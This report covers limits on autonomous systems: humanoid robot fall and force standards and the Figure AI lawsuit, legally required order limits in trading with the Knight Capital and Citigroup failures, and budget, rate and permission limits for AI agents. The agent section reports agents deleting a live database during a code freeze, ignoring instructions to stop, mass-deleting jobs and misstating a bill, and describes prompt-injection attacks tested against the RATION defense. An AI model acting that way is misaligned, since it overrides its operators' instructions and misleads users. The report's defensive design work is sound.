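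The limit covers projectiles fired by a toy, so it would not apply to a robot that bumps into a child. A separate standard, ISO 13482, covers robots that help people at home, such as mobile servants, wearable robots that assist movement and robots that carry people. ISO (2014) excludes toys, flying robots, medical devices and anything faster than 20 km/h (12 mph).

That speed only determines which robots the standard covers. By the collision formula, a 70 kg robot at 20 km/h would transfer 559 J to a 75 kg adult, about 350 times the energy in the chest example above. ISO has marked the 2014 edition for revision, and the draft replacement covers service robots generally, not only those for personal care.

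### Humanoids that can fall

Several companies now want to sell humanoid robots to households. In October 2025 the Norwegian-American company 1X began taking orders for Neo, at $20,000. 1X lists Neo's weight as 30 kg and says the robot can lift 70 kg and carry 25 kg. The Chinese company Unitree lists its smaller G1 at about 35 kg, with a top speed of 2 m/s. Figure AI, an American company, listed its Figure 02 at 70 kg and 1.2 m/s. Its successor, Figure 03, has a soft exterior. In May 2026 Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, said the company would soon lease the robot to households for around $600 a month.

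These machines are slow and no heavier than a person, so bumping into someone while walking is not the main problem. Figure 02 has 50 J of kinetic energy at its listed speed, of which it would transfer 26 J to a 75 kg adult. A fall is much worse. If a robot's centre of mass is halfway up its body, toppling over releases about half its weight times its height:

| Robot | Mass | Height | Energy released in a fall |
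|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 | 35 kg | 1.32 m | 227 J |
| 1X Neo | 30 kg | 1.68 m | 247 J |
| Figure 02 | 70 kg | 1.68 m | 577 J |

If a 1.68 m robot falls stiffly, like a felled pole, its head reaches about 7 m/s (16 mph) just before it hits the floor, whatever its weight. A person underneath would absorb only part of the energy, and a robot that bends its knees as it falls would land more gently. But a toddler sitting on the floor can't be pushed out of the way, so the impact would be more like clamping than a bump.

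Limits on motor force don't prevent a humanoid from falling, because gravity supplies the energy. They could make falls more likely. A humanoid that starts to tip has to move a leg quickly to catch itself, and a cap on the force or speed of its joints may leave it too weak or slow to do so. An emergency stop that cuts power makes a bolted-down arm safer, as long as brakes hold it in place, but it can make a balancing robot collapse. A wide, heavy wheeled base avoids this problem, but a robot with one can't climb stairs or fit through narrow spaces.

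Existing standards largely ignore this hazard. The engineering association IEEE (2025) studied what standards humanoids need and found that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable when it stands still. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Aaron Prather of ASTM ranks stability as the first safety concern for humanoids. He proposes that some organizations develop ways to measure balance while others write rules for how a robot should behave when it becomes unstable. He would also classify robots by their physical capabilities, behavior and use, because a humanoid appearance is a poor guide to risk.

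ISO is working on a standard for these machines, ISO 25785-1, which it describes as covering industrial mobile robots that actively control their own stability, however many legs, wheels or arms they have. A committee is still reviewing the draft. Robotics 24/7's *Rethinking robotic safety* lists hazards that neither the rules for fixed robots nor those for driverless trucks cover well, including how a robot falls, how it recovers its balance and how any part of its body might hit someone as it walks.

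The draft standard is for industrial sites, so it would not cover a humanoid in a living room. Work on a European version began in January 2026, and *prEN ISO 25785-1*, from the German standards body DIN, also leaves out the hazards of dangerous loads such as molten metal and acids. That is a large omission for a humanoid that can carry anything a person can.

### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Robert Gruendel, Figure AI's former head of product safety, has made the most detailed public allegations about how hard a humanoid robot can hit. He sued the company in federal court in California on November 21, 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He claims that Figure fired him days after he warned executives about its robots.

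Gruendel says he ran impact tests on Figure 02 in July 2025. Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes his claims that the robot moved at "super-human speed" and hit with twenty times the force at which pain begins. He calculated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. The reported claims don't give the force in newtons or name the body region whose pain threshold he used. If the threshold was the 280 N that ISO/TS 15066 allows for a blow to the chest or hand, the robot would have hit with 5,600 N.

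He also describes a malfunctioning robot that punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee beside it and leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in the stainless-steel door. Gruendel says he then pushed for an emergency stop button, and that the company cooperated at first but later more or less dropped the project. Landymore reports in *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* that Gruendel alleges the chief engineer had a safety feature removed because he disliked how it looked.

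A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations were "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court". Gruendel says he received a $10,000 raise the day after the impact tests, with a note praising his work. If true, that would count against the company's explanation, though it also suggests that the tests did not immediately turn executives against him. Ngo (2025), in *Engineer says he was fired*, reports that he wants damages and a jury trial. No ruling or settlement appears to be public.

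The dispute is about why Figure fired him, so a verdict might never establish how hard the robot hits. The case still raises the question of who checks a robot's force. Landymore reports that Figure 02 worked on an assembly line at a BMW plant in the United States for 11 months. Figure has since retired the model and melted down most of the robots, so an outside laboratory could repeat the tests on few, if any, of them.

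### Which limits are law

Nearly all the force limits in this field are voluntary. ISO writes standards, and a company has to follow them only if a law, a contract or a regulator requires it.

European Union law requires machines to be safe but leaves most of the numerical limits to standards. Under the Machinery Directive, a manufacturer must assess the risks and declare that its machine complies. If it follows a standard the EU has formally recognized, regulators presume the machine meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. A manufacturer that chooses another method must show that it is just as safe. German law also requires employers to assess each workplace and have the equipment inspected.

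The EU's Machinery Regulation will replace the Machinery Directive on January 20, 2027, and will apply directly in every member state. It requires designers to address the risks of contact between people and machines that share a space, and the psychological stress of working with them, but it sets no force limits in newtons. An independent body must assess any machine-learning system that performs a safety function and whose behavior can evolve. The regulation excludes household appliances that other EU product laws cover, so a manufacturer might argue that a domestic humanoid belongs under those laws instead.

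In the United States, federal law makes the toy standard mandatory, including its limit on projectiles. OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, has no specific standard for robots, but it can penalize an employer who fails to protect workers from a recognized serious hazard. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall of a household robot if a defect creates a substantial risk of injury. However, no federal rule sets a maximum force that a humanoid may exert on its owner.

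## Automated trading: limits on orders set by law

Most force limits for robots are voluntary, but financial regulators in the United States and Europe legally require limits on programs that trade shares. These are among the oldest legal caps on software that acts by itself. A trading program can lose its owner hundreds of millions of dollars in less than an hour and distort prices for everyone else.

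Investors trade by sending orders to an exchange, usually through a broker that is a member. By 2010, many US brokers let customers such as hedge funds send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's identity code. Some of these orders went through no checks, a practice traders called "naked" access. The broker was legally responsible for the orders but might not know about them until afterwards.

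### Why the check sits between the program and the exchange

In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) banned naked access by adopting Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives an example of what the rule was meant to prevent. A faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. People can't react fast enough to stop this, so the rule requires automatic checks that reject bad orders before they reach the exchange.

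Under the rule, a broker must cap the total exposure that each customer's orders can create, and set a similar cap for its own trading. It must also check for orders that look like mistakes, such as duplicates or an order for 2,000 shares at $2 entered as 2 shares at $2,000.

Some brokers wanted to count only completed trades towards the caps. The SEC refused, because a fast program can build up a large exposure before the broker adds up its trades. But some trading strategies complete only a small share of their orders, so counting every order in full would greatly overstate the risk. The SEC therefore lets brokers use a statistical model to discount open orders, which makes the cap less restrictive but reliant on the model's accuracy.

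A broker may also divide a customer's cap among exchanges, for example by splitting a $1 million cap into $200,000 at each of five exchanges. The broker is not allowed to raise the cap at one exchange when the customer leaves another unused, so the caps never total more than $1 million.

The broker must have direct and exclusive control of these limits. Some brokers had relied only on customers' assurances that they had controls, and the SEC objected that such a customer "would be policing itself". A broker may use another company's software for the checks, but not software from the customer or its affiliates. Because the check is separate from the trading program, it can work even if the program is faulty.

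The rule sets no dollar amounts. Each broker chooses limits that suit its business and customers, reviews them at least once a year, and has its chief executive certify that they comply. A single limit for all brokers would be hard to choose, since a loss that would bankrupt a small broker might be trivial for a large one. But letting brokers choose their own limits means that a broker can comply on paper with limits too high to protect it.

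The European Union's rules, known as RTS 6, specify in more detail what firms must limit. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires trading firms to cap the value of each order, the number of shares in it, and the number of messages that a program sends to place, change or cancel orders. Firms must also block orders priced outside a set range. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must disable itself until a designated employee turns it back on. This works much like an action budget for an AI agent. The UK kept these rules after leaving the EU.

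Firms must also have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. It can't reverse completed trades, and someone has to decide to use it, so it is only a backup for the automatic limits.

Exchanges must also block orders with unusually large values or volumes, under *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls* in the handbook of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. But on Eurex, a derivatives exchange, each trading firm sets the maximum order value for its own users, according to Eurex's *Maximum Order Value*. The firm can therefore set the limit too high, even though the exchange enforces it.

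### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a software error cost the firm more than $460 million. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In 2003 the company stopped using the program's Power Peg feature but left the code on its servers. Power Peg had counted the shares it traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

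In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. When the market opened on August 1, 212 customer orders with that setting reached the eighth server and activated the old code, which kept sending small orders to the market because it no longer counted the shares it had already traded.

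In 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own and would have to buy back. Its trades also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but nobody acted on them. Once trading began, SMARS kept sending orders while staff tried to fix the problem. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

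Knight had several limits, but none of them stopped the orders:

- **A price limit.** SMARS could not buy at more than 9.5% above the best available price when it received the customer's order, or sell at more than 9.5% below it. This did not apply to the 212 orders, because they had arrived before the market opened.
- **A position limit.** Knight put trades that it couldn't match to a customer's order into a holding account with a $2 million limit. Exceeding the limit did not stop SMARS from sending orders.
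- **Limits on trading groups.** These covered only some groups and didn't count orders that were still open.

A limit on the size of each order would hardly have helped, since the trades averaged only about 100 shares. Knight needed an aggregate limit that automatically stopped new orders. Its unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a $2 million limit would have stopped the program in about a second, and even a $100 million limit would have stopped it in about 40 seconds. With the $100 million limit, the loss would have been around $7 million if it had shrunk in proportion.

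The holding account was also a poor place for a limit because it combined positions from several sources. Senior staff saw the account growing but couldn't quickly tell why. Their main monitoring tool didn't show the limits or send automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight was already subject to the Market Access Rule, and its staff had concluded that it complied. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when it accidentally traded using test data. It fixed that problem but didn't check whether its systems could send other erroneous orders.

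In the first enforcement action under the rule, Knight paid a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013), less than 3% of what it had already lost from the error.

### Citigroup, May 2, 2022

Ten years later, automatic limits at Citigroup's London trading business stopped most of a much larger mistake. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains how a trader who wanted to sell $58 million of European shares created orders worth $444 billion.

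The trader meant to sell $58 million of a basket, a group of shares traded together, but typed 58 million into the field for units instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,700. The screen should have shown the mistake, but a price feed was down and the software used a price of −1 instead. The field that the trader checked therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked right for a $58 million sale.

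A window then appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The software cancelled the orders that broke hard limits, which a trader can't override. The other warnings concerned soft limits, and the trader dismissed them all with one click. A final window showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| Stage | Number of orders | Value |
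|---|---|---|
| Basket that the trader created | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard limits | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent on after the trader dismissed the warnings | 291 | $196 billion |
| Blocked because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Accepted by the trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended by other controls during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Actually sold | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

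The algorithm was designed to spread the sales over the rest of the day, which slowed them much as a rate limit would. About ten minutes after selling began, the trader noticed an unexpected position that was growing rapidly. Cancelling the orders took several attempts. By then Citigroup had sold 24 times as much as the trader intended, and it lost $48 million. An index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sale.

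The most important missing control was a hard limit on the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022. The London desk had a hard limit of $2 billion per order, but the basket's 349 orders could have totalled almost $700 billion without exceeding it. That limit was about 12,000 times the average order the trader meant to send. It and another hard limit, of 200 million shares per order, blocked $248 billion of orders only because the mistake was so large. If the basket had been a tenth of the size, those orders would have averaged about $430 million, and most would probably have gone through.

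Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. In March 2020 Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% because the pandemic was making prices more volatile. Nobody reviewed it again until after the incident. The FCA found that the original 5% threshold would have suspended more of the orders.

Within two weeks, Citigroup restored the 5% setting, reduced the limit on each order to $250 million and added a $4 billion hard limit on baskets in London. The new basket limit would have stopped the $444 billion mistake, but it is still nearly three times what Citigroup sold that morning. A mistaken $3 billion basket would fall under the limit, although the other controls might stop it.

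The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks and investment firms, fined it another £33.9 million. Both fines included a 30% discount for settling.

### Hard limits, soft limits and warnings

Citigroup's soft limits were much closer to the size of a normal trade. They triggered warnings to the trader for baskets above $100 million, single orders above $50 million, and orders for more than 30% of a stock's average daily trading volume. A hard basket limit of $100 million would have stopped this mistake immediately, but it could have blocked legitimate trades. The trader was hedging a client trade worth about $1.1 billion that morning.

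A soft limit lets a trader continue with an unusual but legitimate order, but it only works if the trader reads the warning. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes an earlier incident in November 2020, when another trader dismissed a warning and sent orders with the wrong price limits. The trader said the same warning window appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. Internal reviews that year found that managers in the cash equities business weren't monitoring how often traders overrode soft limits.

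The warnings in May 2022 were also hard to use. The warning about the $100 million basket limit was at the bottom of the list, and its text was that the software couldn't calculate the basket's value. The trading system also sent 284 alerts about large orders within six seconds, but the staff covering for absent colleagues didn't escalate them. Another monitoring team's system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and that team emailed colleagues 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the sale.

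RTS 6 offers a compromise between hard and soft limits. A firm may submit an order that its limits have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management team must verify the order and a designated person must authorize it, so the trader can't override the block alone. Because exceptions are possible, the firm can set a lower limit without ruling out large trades. Getting approval takes time, which may matter when prices are moving quickly.

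### How limits fail in practice

Three earlier problems at Citigroup show how a firm can weaken its own limits without meaning to. In one, in May 2018, a client wanted Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the day's closing price, so that the two orders would cancel out. An exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff noticed only that the purchase had been rejected, so they split it in two and resubmitted it. The first part, for 2 million shares, went through before the closing auction ended, but the second part and the matching sale did not. The unbalanced purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

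The exchange's limit worked as designed, but splitting the order was enough to get around it. An order's value is also an imperfect proxy for harm. The original order was tiny compared with Citigroup's later $2 billion limit, but it was one and a half times the company's normal daily trading volume. A limit based on daily volume therefore better reflects how far an order might move the price, although it needs reliable data and has to change with trading conditions.

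The PRA also found that traders had changed the maximum order value in another system about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval. Only 31 of these changes raised the limit, and the traders didn't know they needed approval. But a limit that traders can raise themselves does little to stop a trader who wants to exceed it.

In the third case, Citigroup's technology staff turned off some checks that another system was already performing. A bug also turned off the checks on duplicate orders, price and volume. In May 2021, the software sent about 600 orders a second for a single stock. The exchange noticed the problem before Citigroup did, and the orders continued for another 18 minutes. By then the software had generated more than a million orders. The monitoring staff received no alert because the check that should have triggered one was off.

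The PRA criticized Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time instead of following an order through all of them. Such tests can confirm that each system's limits work but miss gaps between the systems.

Even working limits don't prevent every kind of harm. A program can manipulate prices with small orders, for example by misleading other traders with orders meant to be cancelled. RTS 6 therefore also requires firms to monitor their trading for signs of manipulation.

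### When the whole market falls

A firm's limits can't prevent a crash in which many firms sell at once, each within its own limits. On May 6, 2010, US share and futures prices fell more than 5% in a few minutes before quickly recovering. Some exchanges respond to sudden falls with circuit breakers, which pause trading for everyone.

US exchanges halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. The first two halts don't apply near the end of the day. If the index falls 20%, trading stops until the next day. These rules halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

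Circuit breakers halt trading when prices fall by a set amount, which gives traders time to check what is happening. Prices can keep falling once trading resumes, so circuit breakers don't limit anyone's losses. They can also encourage traders to sell before a halt prevents them from doing so. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after it ended trading early on two of the first four days.

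The thresholds also have to be high enough to let trading continue on ordinary bad days. The 4% fall during Citigroup's mistake would not have triggered a US halt. European rules require each exchange to have its own arrangements for managing volatility, according to the FCA's *Article 18 Prevention of disorderly trading conditions*.

### Recent guidance and AI

The Citigroup incident led EU regulators to review firms' trading limits in 2024, according to *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*, a summary by the law firm Linklaters. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) drew on the results in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, reports that ESMA considers hard limits mandatory and strongly recommends soft ones. The briefing is not binding,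 but it indicates how regulators are likely to interpret the existing rules.

The UK's FCA published a review of trading firms' controls in August 2025. The FCA introduced no new rules but told firms to expect continued scrutiny, according to Charles Russell Speechlys' *FCA Multi-Firm Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls*. Most of the firms understood their obligations, but CMS reports that their compliance varied significantly, even allowing for their size and complexity.

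These reviews and the enforcement cases don't show how much the limits have reduced losses overall. When a limit blocks a mistaken order, there is usually no loss and no public record, whereas failures can lead to detailed investigations. The Citigroup case is unusual because it documents both the blocked orders and the failure. The firm's controls stopped or suspended more than $400 billion of orders, but it still sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake.

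ESMA's briefing also covers AI, because trading firms increasingly use it. JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU* reports that trading counts as algorithmic if a computer algorithm determines any parameter of an order, such as its price or timing, even if a person is also involved. Software that only routes orders or processes completed trades doesn't count. An AI agent that chooses the price of a trade would therefore fall under the rules even if a person approved the order.

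Linklaters reports that ESMA also expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. That may be difficult with a large AI model, whose reasoning even its developers can't fully trace. A limit on order value is easier to apply, because the software enforcing it only has to compare the order's value with the limit.

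## AI agents in use: limits on spending, actions and permissions

A trading program mostly sends orders, so a broker can check all of them at a single point before they reach the exchange. An AI agent may send emails, edit files, issue refunds and run other programs during one task, so it needs several kinds of limit, and its owner has to work out where to enforce each one.

An agent works in a loop. A language model receives the user's request and a list of tools, which are programs it can request. It outputs a tool call, a short text that names a tool and gives the details, such as a $40 refund to a particular customer. Ordinary software around the model reads this text, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, which the model uses to choose its next step. The loop repeats until the model signals that it has finished or something else stops it.

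The model only produces text, and nothing happens until other software acts on it. The owner can put a hard limit at that step.

### Instructions, surrounding software and outside services

An owner can write a limit into the agent's instructions, for example by telling it never to refund more than $50. This is a conduct rule, because the model can still write a tool call for $500. The owner can also build the limit into the software that runs the tools, or have an outside service such as a bank apply it. Either can enforce a hard limit, since it only has to compare the amount with $50 and refuse anything larger.

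*Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token* (Malhotra, 2026) describes agents that help run software testing at the AI company Anthropic, where Malhotra is an engineer. He reports that one sentence of written guidance works about 80% of the time. At that rate, if each occasion were independent, an agent would have an 11% chance of following the guidance ten times in a row.

United Nations University's *Why Agentic AI Needs Boundaries Before Freedom* warns that a model can lose track of or misread an instruction over a long series of steps. It recommends blocking risky actions or requiring approval for them, instead of telling the model to ask permission. It cites a security researcher at Meta who reported that an agent handling her inbox began deleting messages and ignored her instructions to stop.

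In July 2025 an agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change the system. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), the agent had acknowledged the instruction, but no software enforced it. The paper reports a similar gap in its own system, where everything an operator could inspect looked correct. To find such gaps, it suggests asking which test would fail if someone deleted the code that enforces the limit. If none would, the limit may exist only in the documentation.

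### Limits on steps, time and tokens

The simplest hard limit stops an agent after a set number of steps or minutes. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, compared eight toolkits for building agents and found that all of them offered both kinds of limit. They also describe a system without these limits, in which two agents repeatedly asked each other for clarification over eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000.

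A step limit controls cost only loosely, because one step can involve far more text than another. Companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word, so many owners set a budget in tokens or dollars.

Choosing one token budget for every model is hard. *GateTruth* (2026), a study of tests for hardware design, measured how many tokens several models used on the same eight tasks. The median was about 25,000 for Claude Opus and 208,000 for Claude Haiku, a smaller model from the same company. A budget of 50,000 tokens would give Opus about twice its median, but would stop Haiku at about a quarter of its own.

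In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed cases of agents overspending from public reports on 21 software projects. In the most serious case, one user lost about $2,150. In a wider set of 110 reports, the most common cause was a loop that kept retrying a failed step. Khan looked specifically for projects with such problems, so the cases show that overspending recurs but not how common it is.

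*BAGEN* (2026) tested five leading agents in four settings and found that they were consistently too optimistic and kept using tokens on tasks they were unlikely to finish. Stopping early saved 28% to 64% of the tokens on failed attempts. More capable agents were only somewhat better at judging their budgets, so owners can't count on better models to solve the problem.

### Agent Contracts

Ye and Tan propose writing all of an agent's limits into one formal contract before it starts:

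C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ)

The agent's contract has seven parts: a description of the input (I), a description of the required output (O), the agent's tools and skills (S), its budgets (R), its time limit (T), the definition of success (Φ) and the conditions for stopping (Ψ). R can contain several budgets, such as 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services and $5. The contract ends when the agent uses up any one of them.

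The agent sees how much of its budget remains, which works as a soft limit. After each action, separate software counts what the agent has used and halts it if it has exceeded a budget. Providers report total tokens only when a reply is complete, so the software can stop the next call but can't stop a single call from overshooting. The agents' software in *GateTruth* had the same weakness because it checked the budget only between calls.

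The main experiment used 70 programming problems. One agent wrote code, and another tested it and either approved it or asked for changes. The agents attempted each problem once under a contract that limited them to three rounds and 50,000 tokens, and once with up to six rounds and no token limit.

| | No contract | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Average rounds | 3.00 | 1.71 |
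| Average calls to the model | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

The contract cut token use by 90% and its variance by a factor of 525. The 50,000-token budget can't have caused the saving, because if even one run had reached 50,000 tokens, the variance would have been about three times what Ye and Tan report. The saving must have come from the limits on rounds and calls or from telling the agents about their budgets, but the experiment doesn't separate these two causes.

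The agents solved 37 problems with a contract and 42 without one. The five-problem difference isn't statistically significant, but an experiment with 70 problems could easily miss a real loss of that size.

In another experiment, three agents researched and wrote up 50 topics with a shared budget of 100,000 tokens. Ye and Tan report that the budgets the software gave the three agents never added up to more than the total, as their conservation rule requires. This shows only that the software divided the budget correctly, and an agent could still exceed its share. In one run, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the software halted it.

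### Reserving the cost in advance

Software can avoid going over budget by reserving the most a call could cost before making it, as a hotel puts a hold on a guest's card. If the remaining budget can't cover that amount, the software refuses the call. Otherwise it makes the call and returns any unused money to the budget. Khan built a system like this, and it never exceeded its budget in 160 live test runs.

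The drawback is that the maximum is usually much higher than the actual cost. The default version of Khan's system set aside about six times the actual cost on average, with a median of two and a half times. At six times, an agent with $1 left can't make a call that would have cost 20 cents. Counting the tokens more exactly beforehand removes most of this waste but adds roughly one to two seconds to each call.

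The method also fails for models that reason at length before answering, because their providers charge for hidden reasoning that the usual limit on reply length doesn't cover. For these models, Khan recommends relying mainly on the provider's controls.

*Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system that also reserves the maximum in advance and charges the full amount when it can't measure what a call used. But if the accounting fails after the agent has acted, the software can't undo the action. For example, it can't reverse a refund that has left the bank, even if it later finds that the refund exceeded the agent's budget.

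### Budgets that several agents share

Agents often give parts of a task to other agents, which makes budgets harder to enforce. Suppose two agents share $10. If both check the balance before either spends, both see $10, and each can spend $8. Khan reproduced this problem with a simple shared counter. The agents overspent in all 30 runs, but never overspent with three versions that handled simultaneous requests properly.

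*Concordat* (2026) presents software in which an agent that delegates work must first give up part of its own budget, so two agents can't spend the same dollar. An early version had two bugs in the code that was supposed to enforce the limits. It accepted negative amounts, so an agent could have added $10 to its own budget by giving a helper −$10. It also let agents keep working after their dollar budget had run out. The developers have fixed both bugs.

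### Limits on changes per hour

Token budgets limit what an agent costs to run, but that cost may have little to do with the damage the agent does. Malhotra describes a cleanup agent that deleted about 200 computing jobs in 90 seconds, affecting the work of around 20 engineers. It was supposed to delete only jobs no longer useful, but part of its filter was empty, so the filter matched every job. The agent was using Malhotra's access, which let it delete all of them. Some were long training runs that may not have saved their progress.

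A neighboring team then added a rate limit to the job management system. It allows a fixed number of deletions per hour for each type of item in each area. People can bypass the limit in exceptional cases, but not from inside an agent's session. Malhotra estimates a limit like this would have stopped the agent after a few tens of deletions.

Because the allowance refills, the agent can continue its routine work without anyone approving more. But for the same reason, the rate limit caps only the speed of the damage. With a limit of 30 deletions an hour, a faulty agent that nobody was watching would still reach 200 in about six hours. The limit gives people time to respond if they find out that something is wrong.

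Malhotra's team therefore also uses alerts that track an agent's total activity. One of its agents opens an investigation whenever a test fails. One morning it opened far more than usual, and an alert notified the engineer on duty. Each investigation looked reasonable on its own, but dozens of the failures had the same cause. The team told the agent to look for shared causes before opening separate investigations.

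A rate limit also has to track the right agent. If an agent can choose the name it gives with each request, it can get a fresh allowance by changing that name. At Anthropic, all of an agent's outgoing requests pass through a proxy, a separate program that adds the agent's identity. Jobs the agent starts inherit that identity, so they count towards the same limits.

### Ceilings on each action and on the total

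For an agent that handles money, the owner can cap each payment. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, propose that an agent serving customers may take an action a by itself only if

v(a) ≤ κ

where v(a) is the size of the action, such as the amount of a refund, and κ is the agent's ceiling. A person has to approve anything larger. The rule takes no account of how confident the model is, because a model can be confident and wrong. Aldridge and Krawciw recommend lower ceilings for agents with more autonomy, and want someone outside the team that built the agent to set and review them.

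They add a second limit, K, on the total size of all actions within a set period, the kind of control Knight Capital lacked. If the agent exceeds K, it can't act alone again until someone reviews what happened. They don't report testing either limit on a working agent.

A refund agent limited to $50 per refund can lose $10,000 in a day if it makes 200 mistaken refunds. A daily cap of $1,000 limits the loss to that amount, but running more copies raises it again, as with the purchasing program in the first section. If 30 copies each have their own $1,000 cap, together they can lose $30,000 a day. To keep the total loss to $1,000, all the copies have to share one cap.

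Aldridge and Krawciw recommend monitoring the total across agents that use the same model, because a model update could cause all of them to make the same mistake at once.

Dollar limits also miss harm that has no price. If the refund agent wrongly deletes a customer's record, it has spent nothing, so neither limit stops it. Aldridge and Krawciw suggest scoring such actions on a severity scale that each institution defines for itself. The company could then require approval for any action above a certain score, but how well this worked would depend on how accurately someone had guessed the importance of a record.

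An agent can also cause a loss just by giving wrong information. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a discount for bereaved travelers after buying his ticket. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to pay. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for the chatbot's statement and awarded Moffatt $812.02.

The chatbot had made no payment, so a ceiling on payments would not have applied. Aldridge and Krawciw would count what a customer could foreseeably do after relying on an agent's statement. That would be much harder to enforce than a limit on refunds, because the software would have to predict what each statement might lead a customer to do before showing it to them.

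### Limits based on the user's request

A company can set one ceiling for all refunds, but a general-purpose agent may do tasks as varied as booking flights and sorting invoices, which may need different limits. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sets new limits for each task. It is mainly a defense against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent reads.

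Before the agent starts, a language model extracts any limits from the user's request. These can restrict a detail such as an email's recipient, the size of one action (at most $200 per transfer) or a total (at most three emails). The system also uses similar past tasks to list the allowed tools and set thresholds for the number of tool calls, calls that change something or contact someone, and tokens. By default, each threshold is set at a level that 95% of the past tasks stayed below.

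Ordinary software then checks every tool call before it runs. The limits from the user's request and the list of tools are hard limits, while the thresholds based on past tasks are soft limits. When the agent reaches a soft limit, the software holds the call and prompts the agent to reconsider, then raises the threshold by half. If the agent persisted through six warnings, the threshold would be more than eleven times its original level.

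Du and colleagues tested RATION on four sets of simulated tasks. It reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 38.7% to 16.5% on the hardest set, and to 1.4% or less on the other three. The table shows the results on one of those three, AgentDyn, as they added one kind of limit at a time.

| Limits in use | Successful attacks | Tasks completed during attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 55.1% |
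| Limits from the request on single actions | 22.4% | 59.4% |
| Also totals from the request | 9.1% | 63.0% |
| Also a list of allowed tools | 5.9% | 63.6% |
| Also thresholds from past tasks | 1.4% | 57.3% |

Adding aggregate limits to the limits on single actions cut successful attacks by more than half. Without an aggregate limit, a hidden instruction could make an agent restart a service again and again, which would keep the service offline even though each restart might be within the agent's permissions.

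The limits also helped when there was no attacker. In one test, the user asked for a web address that didn't exist. Without a defense, the agent did something unsafe in 83% of runs, such as searching parts of the site that nobody had asked about. The best of the other defenses in that test reduced this to 25%, and RATION reduced it to zero.

RATION depends on a language model to set the limits correctly, even though ordinary software enforces them. It also relies on the descriptions that tell the agent what each tool does. When attackers could alter these descriptions and adapt to the defense, their success rate in one group of tasks rose from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%. Restoring the original descriptions before each task lowered the rate to 1.2%.

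The software checks tool calls but not what the agent tells the user. In one test, the agent correctly looked up a bill for $75.89 but told the user it was $80. A spending limit would not catch this error, or the one Air Canada's chatbot made, because both were false statements to a user rather than payments.

### Payments that a user approves in advance

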